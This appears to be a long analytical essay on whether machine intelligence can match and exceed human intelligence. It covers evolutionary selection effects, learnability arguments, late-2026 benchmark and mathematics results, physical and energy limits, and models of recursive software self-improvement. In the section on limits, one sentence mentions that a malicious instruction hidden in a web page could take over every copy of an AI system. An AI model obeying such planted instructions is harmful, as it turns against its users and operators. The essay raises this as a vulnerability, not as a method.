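Every civilisation that evolved will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens. This is true if intelligence evolves easily and most planets with life eventually produce it. It is also true if evolving intelligence takes so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces it, because there is nobody on the other planets to notice the failure.

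So the observation "we evolved" seems to have a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, and evidence that is equally likely either way cannot favour one of them:

P(easy given that we evolved) / P(hard given that we evolved) = P(easy) / P(hard) × 1/1.

This is an observation selection effect. Whether it leaves the odds unchanged depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their existence as a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers like them.

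Suppose a coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a room. Someone who wakes up in one of these rooms and uses only self-sampling thinks heads and tails are equally likely. If they also use self-indication, they think tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people who could be having this experience.

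The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose there are a million planets with life, and intelligence evolves on half of them if it is easy and on one if it is hard. Starting from even odds, self-sampling leaves the odds unchanged, while self-indication moves them to 500,000 to 1 in favour of easy. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, self-indication would outweigh almost any biological evidence. They also point out that, under self-indication, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like them has to become certain of it. This makes self-indication an uncomfortable basis for a forecast about engineering, and anyone who rejects it has to look at the biological evidence.

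### What crows, octopuses and timing add

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence, and whatever it requires, evolved at least once among the observers' own ancestors, but not that it evolved again elsewhere. So when unrelated animals have evolved the same ability independently, that is evidence that the ability is not very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, one captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food.

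This counts against the idea that it took extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to a clever animal's brain. It doesn't show how much luck the nervous system itself took, because that evolved once and all these animals inherited it. Their common ancestor might also have had some obscure lucky feature that made big brains possible later. No other lineage has reached the human level, so the last step could still be the hard one, although humans may have got there first and prevented others from following.

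The physicist Brandon Carter thought the timing of evolution suggested that intelligence rarely evolves. Intelligence took more than 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the planet will stay habitable for only about another billion. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, people should have expected to find themselves on a younger planet. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched the lifetime of the Sun. Carter concluded that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve than most planets last, and that it appeared on Earth in time by luck.

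But the timing also limits how many lucky steps there were. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable period, T. If evolution has to complete n hard steps in order, its chance of finishing by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets that finish at all, the share that finish by time t is then

(t/T)ⁿ.

Intelligent life evolved on Earth after about 80% of the planet's habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that if evolving intelligence takes 7 hard steps, 21% of the planets that produce it would do so that early. The same formula gives about 1% for 20 hard steps and two in ten billion for 100.

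The formula depends on the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. Hanson compared the steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour, when we hear only about the successes. In those successes, a lock that usually takes ten hours and one that usually takes a million years will have taken similar times to open. The timing therefore makes hundreds of lucky steps very unlikely, but a single step with odds of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against it would produce the same timing as a less improbable hard step.

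Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step happened in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. Even one might be enough to make evolution's result hard for engineers to repeat. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, describes how such a step could stay hidden. In its scenario, a crucial brain component appears by sheer luck and replaces a cruder version that did a similar job, and ordinary selection then keeps improving everything around it.

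If evolution needed luck to produce intelligence, that is an obstacle for engineers only if the luck was in the design of brains. Someone who builds computers does not need to repeat a fluke in the origin of the cell. Most of the evidence from animals and timing is about the design of brains, so it still moderately supports the claim that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

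Even if intelligence was easy for evolution to produce, it might not be easy for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom note that optimism about engineers has to rest on something other than the argument from evolution, and that someone with enough of that optimism would not need the argument. Engineers could get around this problem by copying the evolutionary process itself. With enough computing power, they could run a program that varies candidate designs, tests them and keeps the best.

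Most of the cost would be in testing, because each candidate brain has to develop, learn and act before anyone can score it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each make 10²⁴ neurons, and they allow ten times as many to cover all other animals. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a project that wanted to finish in a year would have to run a billion times faster than life:

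operations per second = 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × operations per second for each neuron.

Their most detailed neuron models take about 10¹⁰ operations per second, which brings the total to 10⁴⁴. They put the low end at 10³¹, though their figures for the coarsest models, 1 to 10 operations per second, give at least 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and they concluded that even a century of progress at the then-recent rate would not close the gap. Faster progress since then has not changed that conclusion much. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. At that rate, it would take about 90 years to get from the Frontier supercomputer's 10¹⁸ operations per second to 10³⁴ for the same money.

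These totals assume that engineers would be as wasteful as nature. Much of natural selection went into things other than intelligence, such as the arms race between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck on designs that a person would see how to improve. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they could not tell which. Taking 25 from their low estimate leaves 10⁶ operations a second, which any phone can do, while taking 5 from their high estimate leaves 10³⁹, which is far too many to be feasible.

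The total also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. A physically realistic one could take far more computing power than their brains, but Shulman and Bostrom doubted that it would have to be realistic, since an artificial setting designed to reward reasoning might work better than a simulated savannah. If intelligence evolved on Earth by a fluke, engineers might also have to simulate many planets before it evolved on one. The total is barely an estimate, and Shulman and Bostrom themselves doubted that the possible reductions in computation would be large enough to make the argument work.

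### Learning from people

The developers of today's leading systems instead train a neural network on an enormous collection of text and other records of human activity. The network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts each connection so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Developers then train it further on tasks where a person or a program can score the result.

Building machines that learn from people avoids much of the problem with selection effects. Even if human intelligence was a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident, it now exists, and people have written down a great deal of what they do with it. A system that learns from those records does not depend on the accident happening again, but it does require human behaviour to be learnable from examples in a reasonable time.

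In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have proved that engineers could not make a machine think by having it learn from data. They are willing to treat human thinking as a form of computation, so they do not deny that a machine could think in principle.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that chooses acceptable behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would:

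P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The situation s is described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of acceptable behaviours in s, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of 1/n. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time. If her task is intractable, human-level performance seems out of the question.

The proof starts from a problem that computer scientists know to be intractable on standard assumptions. Someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They must determine which is true. If Ingenia had a fast method, she could run it on these strings and see whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve the intractable problem quickly, so she cannot have one. Van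 Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems people build in the near future can be at best "decoys" of human cognition.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on arbitrary strings of bits, in which case Ingenia could not use it to solve the intractable problem and there would be no contradiction.

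He also shows that the proof would establish far too much. Nothing in its mathematics is specific to people, so it would also apply to sorting photographs by content, which neural networks have done well since 2012, and even to learning whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey.

This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about human-level AI. The theorem still proves that no fast method can learn every learnable pattern, but computer scientists already knew that. A summary of van Rooij's work in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch academic site, includes the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions all the time. For example, they give image networks a structure that suits images.

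Guerzhoy doesn't think the proof is easy to repair. Someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove things about it, and then show that no helpful assumption about its structure would make it learnable. Finding unlearnable parts of human behaviour, such as messages encrypted with a secret key, wouldn't be enough, because a machine could fail to predict those and still be intelligent. He adds that he has not proved the opposite either. Whether human intellectual work has enough structure to be learned is an empirical question, and by late 2026 there was a lot of evidence about it.

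### What the systems of late 2026 can do

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can finish, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. In spring 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short, so this figure partly reflects the limit of the test.

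ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing what people mean by figuring things out. It puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twice on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. The lower score is fairer for comparing it with other models, but the higher one is also relevant to what engineers can build, because engineers built the harness too.

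The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so comparisons with older scores are rough.

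Landgrebe and Smith reject this kind of evidence in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), arguing that test questions leak into training data, that the tests are badly made, and that developers optimise for the scores. The errors in FrontierMath support their criticism of how tests are made. But leaked answers cannot explain a correct solution to a previously unsolved problem, and AI companies announced many such solutions in the autumn of 2026.

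| Claim | Announced by | State of checking by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The equations of fluid flow, with an outside force, can break down (Navier–Stokes) | OpenAI, September | Appears correct to mathematicians, but not fully vetted |
| The cost of multiplying large n × n matrices grows no faster than about n^2.25 (the old record was about n^2.37) | OpenAI, October | Independent mathematicians wrote up the argument and extended it |
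| Hundreds of manuscripts on many problems | OpenAI, October | Many have machine-checkable proofs; OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, November | Several independent programs checked the proof |
| VP is not VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | Anthropic and OpenAI separately, November | Rival claims, not settled results |
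| Six papers by a team of AI agents, one on factoring whole numbers | Google | No outside expert had checked them by 28 November |

The Navier–Stokes assessment comes from the Gulf News article *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. The entries on matrices, VP and Google's papers rely on commentator Bauschard's round-up in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) and deserve less confidence than the Riemann result.

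The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

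Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relied on only Lean's three standard axioms. Dozens of other people compiled the library and got the same result, so the finding does not depend only on his checks, which he ran with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool. He also checked an extension of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions, which the joint statement did not certify.

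This leaves very little doubt that the proof is correct, but more doubt about what it shows, because Claude did not work alone. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, though TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. One team has already cut the proof to about 76,000 lines (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), so people may understand it before long.

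Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is less clear. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, said OpenAI followed the same approach as the two of them. Others accused the company of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denies this. If the accusation is true, the result is weaker evidence of independent discovery, though the proof could still be correct.

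### The remaining doubts

Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for machines because a program like Lean can check a proof reliably in minutes. The difficulty of testing made rerunning evolution so demanding, and nobody can test a ten-year business plan or a foreign policy the way Lean checks a proof. Landgrebe and Smith's main claim is about such open-ended environments, where the past is a poor guide to the future, so a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would do little to refute it. However, people manage to act in these environments without predicting them in detail.

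Reliability is a more practical worry. A system that succeeds half the time is useful if someone can check its work and try again, but not if mistakes are harmful or hard to spot. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the 80% horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. At that pace, it would reach 4 hours 49 minutes in a little over a year, so requiring 80% reliability seems to delay progress rather than prevent it. But many jobs need far better than 80%, and these figures don't show how long that would take.

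Some prominent researchers still think language models are the wrong approach. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in an interview with the French magazine Alliancy (2026). He has long argued that a system needs to learn how the physical world works from something richer than text. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was general intelligence. He has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable on their own and need to be combined with older, rule-based software. The Riemann proof fits his view rather well, since people trust it only because a rule-based program checked it.

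Neither LeCun nor Marcus denies that engineers could build human-level machine intelligence in some other way. If LeCun is right, today's systems are a poor guide to when it will arrive, and the recent scores should count for less. On Marcus's view, engineers may need to combine existing methods.

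## Biological limits that software does not share

There is little reason to think human intelligence is close to the best that anything could achieve, so machine intelligence may be able to surpass it. Natural selection produced the human brain under tight limits unrelated to what intelligence requires. It also favoured traits that helped people have more surviving children, and those traits are only loosely connected to good reasoning.

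Energy was one of these limits. The brain runs on about 10 to 20 watts, and *Information Thermodynamics* (2024) notes that its energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. A brain with twice as many neurons would need about twice as much energy, and people had to find or catch the food to supply it. Skull size was another limit, since a newborn's head already barely fits through its mother's pelvis.

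Lack of space also keeps signals slow. In the insulated fibres that connect distant parts of the brain, speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness, according to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*. A fibre ten times as fast is therefore about ten times as thick and takes up a hundred times the volume. These fibres fill about half of the human brain, according to *Making BREAD*, a review of what AI could borrow from biology. Making them all ten times as fast would take the space of about fifty brains, and signals would have further to travel, which would cancel much of the gain.

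Evolution also works by small inherited changes, and every intermediate version has to survive. In his Idle Words talk, Cegłowski compared intelligence to speed. A motorcycle can outrun a cheetah, though someone who had seen only animals might think nothing could. Evolution could not produce a motorcycle because no series of small changes to an animal leads to one.

Selection for reproduction may have made people worse at reasoning. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes a theory that people evolved to believe what is socially useful. On this theory, believing that they will succeed helps people persuade others to join them. A machine without that evolutionary history need not have the same bias, although one that learns from human writing may well pick it up.

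People are also probably closer to the minimum intelligence that science requires than to the maximum possible. If intelligence rose gradually, the first species clever enough to do science would have started doing it almost as soon as it reached that level, by evolutionary standards, and people are that species.

The limits on human brains don't show how much smarter than people software could become. Cegłowski allowed that the smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as a person. Sotala cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations a second, while the brain may do the equivalent of about 10¹⁵. The computer figure is a theoretical limit set by physics, far beyond what engineers can build today.

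### Signal speed and speed of thought

A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre covers about 300 kilometres in that time.

Only the brain's fastest fibres come close to 100 metres a second. *Axon diameters and conduction velocities in the macaque pyramidal tract* reports a median of 47 metres a second, and a maximum of 94, for fibres that carry commands from a monkey's main motor area. In *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023) tested the long connections between brain regions by applying small electrical pulses to the brains of 74 epilepsy patients and timing the response elsewhere on the surface. In adults it typically took 20 to 30 milliseconds, a speed of 3 to 6 metres a second, including the time the receiving neurons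 took to respond. Light in an optical fibre covers 5,000 kilometres in 25 milliseconds, so two parts of a machine could sit at opposite ends of a continent and exchange signals about as quickly as two regions of one brain.

Light in a fibre travels two million times as fast as a nerve signal moving at 100 metres a second. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. AI Impacts reprinted the passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. In Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, the writer Sam Harris imagined a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers but a million times faster, and calculated that it would do 20,000 years of their work in a week.

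But a higher clock rate does not translate directly into faster thought, because a processor does only a small piece of arithmetic in each cycle and a thought may need billions of pieces. The brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons work in parallel, while a computer usually has far fewer processing units and has to do more of the work in sequence. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a mind that ran a million times faster in the same way would need 10²¹. The Frontier supercomputer performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 21 megawatts, according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023). At that efficiency, one such mind would need about 600 Frontiers and 12 gigawatts, roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors.

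*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more careful estimate. It allows a thousand transistor steps in a row for each neural signal and still concludes that a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. This may fairly describe what physics allows, but it assumes hundreds of transistors dedicated to each neuron, and today's AI systems do not run on such hardware.

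Large language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the computer has to read the strengths of the model's connections from memory. If there are 100 billion of these strengths, stored in one byte each, a chip that reads 3 trillion bytes a second can produce at most 30 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic is. Splitting the model across several chips helps until they spend most of their time passing results to one another. Genewein and colleagues warn that both kinds of delay can become the main limit on speed as models grow.

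Moving data also produces heat. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites figures indicating that fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

Commercial services have typically delivered text from large models at very roughly 50 to 200 tokens a second. This is about 15 to 60 times as fast as a person talks, far less than a million times. Models can read much faster than they write, because all the words are there from the start and the computer can process them together. Genewein and colleagues say that today's models can take in several books in seconds. A person needs about seven hours to read 100,000 words, so the models read thousands of times as fast. Neither ratio quite measures speed of thought, since a model may write pages of intermediate reasoning about something a person sees at a glance.

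Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, describes the general problem. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel on n processors, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

When 95% of a job can run in parallel, even a million processors make it only 20 times as fast, because the other 5% still takes as long as before. The same arithmetic applies to Harris's machine. If a thousandth of its work was waiting for an experiment or a reply, thinking a million times as fast would make the whole job only about a thousand times as fast. In a week, the machine would do about 19 years of work instead of 20,000.

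That would still be a large advantage. Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. He also notes that people often use extra processors to take on a bigger problem in the same time rather than to finish the old one sooner.

### Size, copies and memory

A computer can fill a warehouse and connect to other computers. Extra hardware might let a machine consider more things at once than a person, whose working memory holds only four or five items. Sotala adds that brain size correlates with intelligence within rats and humans, and across species. This is only loose evidence that larger brains are more intelligent, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human one.

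Unlike a person, a trained program can be copied exactly, and each copy needs only a computer to run on. Raising and educating a person for skilled work takes two or three decades, and Sotala cites a cost of more than $200,000 for the first 18 years in the United States. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, whereas the cost of training a surgeon has never fallen at anything like that rate. If the fourfold decline continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

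Bostrom expected many copies of one program to cooperate better than people do because they would share a goal, but this depends on what the goal is. A thousand copies of a program designed to get a bridge built would all work towards the same bridge, while a thousand emulations of an ambitious person might compete for the same promotion. Copies are also bad at checking one another. Human groups do well partly because their members know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of identical language models can gain in the same way.

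In principle, copies of a neural network can share what they learn almost directly. If a thousand copies each deal with different customers, the operator can use each copy's mistakes to calculate how its connections should change, then apply the average change to all thousand. Bostrom imagined a billion copies similarly synchronising their memories every hour. He recognised that this requires a common format, which the first brain emulations would not have. Today's models mostly can't do it either, because developers freeze their connections before release, and learning continuously during use remains an unsolved problem. What one copy learns usually reaches the others through written notes or the training of the next model.

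Software is also much easier to experiment on than a brain. An engineer, or the program itself, could make thousands of copies, change each one slightly, test them all and keep the best. Better algorithms can bring very large gains. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Most programs will not have as much inefficiency to remove.

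Cegłowski doubted that minds can improve themselves by altering their own workings. He argued that he could not become a great neurosurgeon by finding the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery and operating on it, because everything in a brain is connected to everything else. Trained neural networks seemed just as opaque to him, and he saw no way to adjust them except by retraining them on more data.

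Trial and error partly answers his objection, since evolution improved brains without understanding them. But it works only if the tests measure the right thing, and the harm from some changes may take a long time to appear. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and say that nobody yet has a scalable way to score general intelligence above the human level. Sotala concedes that many of the advantages on his list, including better cooperation and the transfer of skills, shrink if minds turn out to be hard to understand and modify.

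Memories that people have not passed on disappear when they die, while a program's state can last as long as someone keeps a copy. Operators can pause the program for years or move it to a new machine. Sotala describes how emulated workers could avoid tiredness: save a worker's state when rested and restore it whenever fatigue sets in. The restored worker would remember nothing since the save, so this would suit repetitive work better than a long project.

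### Energy and Landauer's limit

Brains are very energy-efficient. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it does about 600 times as many operations per joule as the Frontier supercomputer. But estimates of the brain's computation vary so much that the ratio could easily be 6 or 60,000.

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues from the gap that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because a system running on present chips would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. It does not claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle.

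A machine does not have to think the way a brain does, so the power needed to imitate biology in detail seems a poor guide to what machine intelligence requires. The supercomputer behind the Blue Brain Project, which simulated brain tissue, used about 400,000 watts, but the systems of late 2026 already do research-level mathematics on the existing electricity supply.

Cost also matters more than efficiency. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. A machine could therefore use 35 times as much power as a brain for the same work and still be much cheaper to power than a person is to employ. A billion such chips, however, would use about a fifth of the world's electricity. Energy therefore seems more likely to limit how many capable machines can run than to prevent any from existing.

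Physics does set a minimum. Whenever a computer erases one bit of information, it must release at least

E = k_B T ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. This is Landauer's limit. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives its value as about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. If the brain were already close to it, no ordinary computer could do the same work for much less energy.

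*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) claims that the brain's energy use is very close to the physical minimum. Its model of neurons implies a minimum of 2.37 watts, and the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, an efficiency of 79%. But at Landauer's limit, 2.37 watts could erase about 8 × 10²⁰ bits a second. About 10¹⁴ signals cross synapses each second, so that is millions of bits per signal. The model seems to count every detail of a neuron's changing voltage as information, and the brain may not use most of it. The paper calls the figure a rough reference.

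A measurement in blowflies, cited in *Brain activity and cognition* (2015), gives a very different figure of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each bit of visual information, some 17 million times Landauer's limit. A fly's visual system is a poor stand-in for a human brain, but this figure was at least measured, and it suggests that much more efficient machines are physically possible. An ambitious but realistic target for future electronics is some tens of k_B T per bit, within about a hundred times the limit. Computers could go below the limit by never erasing anything, though probably not at useful speeds.

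### Limits that software exchanges for others

Some biological limits do not apply to software at all. No birth canal restricts its size, and it does not have to die of old age. In other cases, software has a different limit instead.

| Limit on brains | What software can do | What limits it instead |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 watts | Draw megawatts | Power stations, cooling and less efficient hardware |
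| Slow nerve signals | Send signals at close to the speed of light | Moving data between memory and processors |
| One lifetime of experience | Learn from the records of millions of people | The supply of good data |
| Small, blind changes | Test deliberate changes quickly | The quality of the tests |
| Separate individuals | Work as many exact copies | Weaknesses that every copy has |

AI systems' need for data is a serious weakness. Genewein and colleagues mention text collections of three trillion tokens, which would take a person about 50,000 years to read at eight hours a day. People become competent adults on a tiny fraction of that. The supply of high-quality text may run out later this decade. Developers are already turning to simulations and model-generated text, which help most where a program can check the results.

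Cegłowski made the related argument that more intelligent animals take longer to grow up, and that an AI would have to learn about the world and its people only as fast as they move and talk. He may be right about skills that need practice with real people. But a computer can read written records much faster than people wrote them, and once one copy of an AI has learned something, further copies can be made that already know it.

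He is more convincing on how much intelligence depends on its surroundings. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, he said, it would take centuries before they could make chips again. An AI stranded there would do worse. The designers could at least find food, whereas an AI needs specialised chips from a few very complicated factories, a constant supply of power, and people or robots to repair it. A human brain grows from a single cell, runs on ordinary food and usually keeps working for decades even as some of its neurons die.

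People also differ in ways that protect them as a group. A disease or a confidence trick rarely affects everyone. But if a malicious instruction hidden in a web page takes over one copy of an AI system, it will probably take over the others too.

### Whether more intelligence would be available and useful

Systems that learn from people might also stop near the human level because they have only human ideas to work with. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They suspect that a modern model trained on just as much text, all from before Newton, could not have derived general relativity because it would have lacked concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus.

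The Riemann proof is some evidence against a low ceiling, since no human yet fully understands it, but a proof can be new without containing new concepts. Even if the ceiling is real, it applies to individual machines. Millions of fast copies at about the human level could still achieve more together than any human organisation, if they could coordinate and the work did not require an idea that none of them could have.

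Cegłowski also questioned whether more intelligence would help much. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that the Australian army lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s. These are good examples of what intelligence can't do quickly or without physical means. But people decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed, and a bounty scheme later killed tens of thousands of emus. This took tools, money and organisation rather than individual cleverness, but people built those up over a long time by being cleverer than the animals.

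For some problems, even a huge advantage in speed helps very little. If a planner can find the best combination of n items only by checking all 2ⁿ combinations, a machine a million times faster can handle just 20 more items in the same time. Clever approximations often avoid that search, but thinking cannot supply missing measurements, and even a very fast machine would have to wait for a crop to grow or a patient to recover.

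## When self-improvement speeds up and when it slows down

Good's intelligence explosion doesn't follow from his premises as he stated them. A better designer faces harder design problems, because earlier designers have already made the easy improvements. If the difficulty grows faster than the designers' ability, each improvement takes longer than the last. Chalmers thought this was perhaps the most promising way to resist his own version of the argument, and in 2012 he was mildly disappointed that none of his 27 commentators had concentrated on it.

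Researchers have since reduced the dispute to the value of one number, the returns to software research, or r. It is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles.

### The condition in the simplest model

Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, March 2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month on a fixed amount of hardware. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same hardware can then run two researchers.

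Suppose each researcher writes one paper a month, the second doubling takes six papers, and the third takes 18. Two researchers finish the second doubling in three months, and four researchers finish the third in four and a half, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up even though improvements are still getting harder to find.

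The general version takes only a few lines. Write S for software efficiency and E for cumulative research effort. By the definition of r, S grows in proportion to E^r, so E has to grow in proportion to S^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of S also doubles the number of researchers. The time per doubling changes by the factor

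2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

| r | Effort compared with the previous doubling | Time compared with the previous doubling | Months per doubling, if the first takes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 ... |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 1, 1, 1, 1 ... |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1, 2, 4, 8 ... |

When r is 2, the infinite series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 months. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely efficient by then. When r is 1, efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate. When r is below 1, efficiency keeps growing, but the rate falls over time.

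When r is below 1, progress slows over time, but it can still be fast if the starting pace is high enough. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would become about 30 times as efficient in ten months. Forethought compares this very roughly with a year of AI progress at the then-current pace, including the gains from better and more plentiful hardware, except that it would start from systems that could already do all AI research.

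### What stops the series

Software can't keep improving forever on the same hardware. No program will make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top expert, for example. As software approaches the best that its hardware allows, r must fall towards zero, and progress starts to slow once r drops below 1.

Thorstad uses world population to show how extrapolating from a period of fast growth can go wrong. Population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

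A lot depends on how far away the limit is. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025). They supposed that the first AI able to automate AI research would take about 10²⁸ operations to train. A person's lifetime of learning takes something like 10²⁴, which suggests that training efficiency could improve ten-thousandfold just by matching people. Human learning is probably far from optimal too. In 30 years a brain takes in only about 10⁹ seconds of experience, far less data for its number of synapses than AI developers consider efficient.

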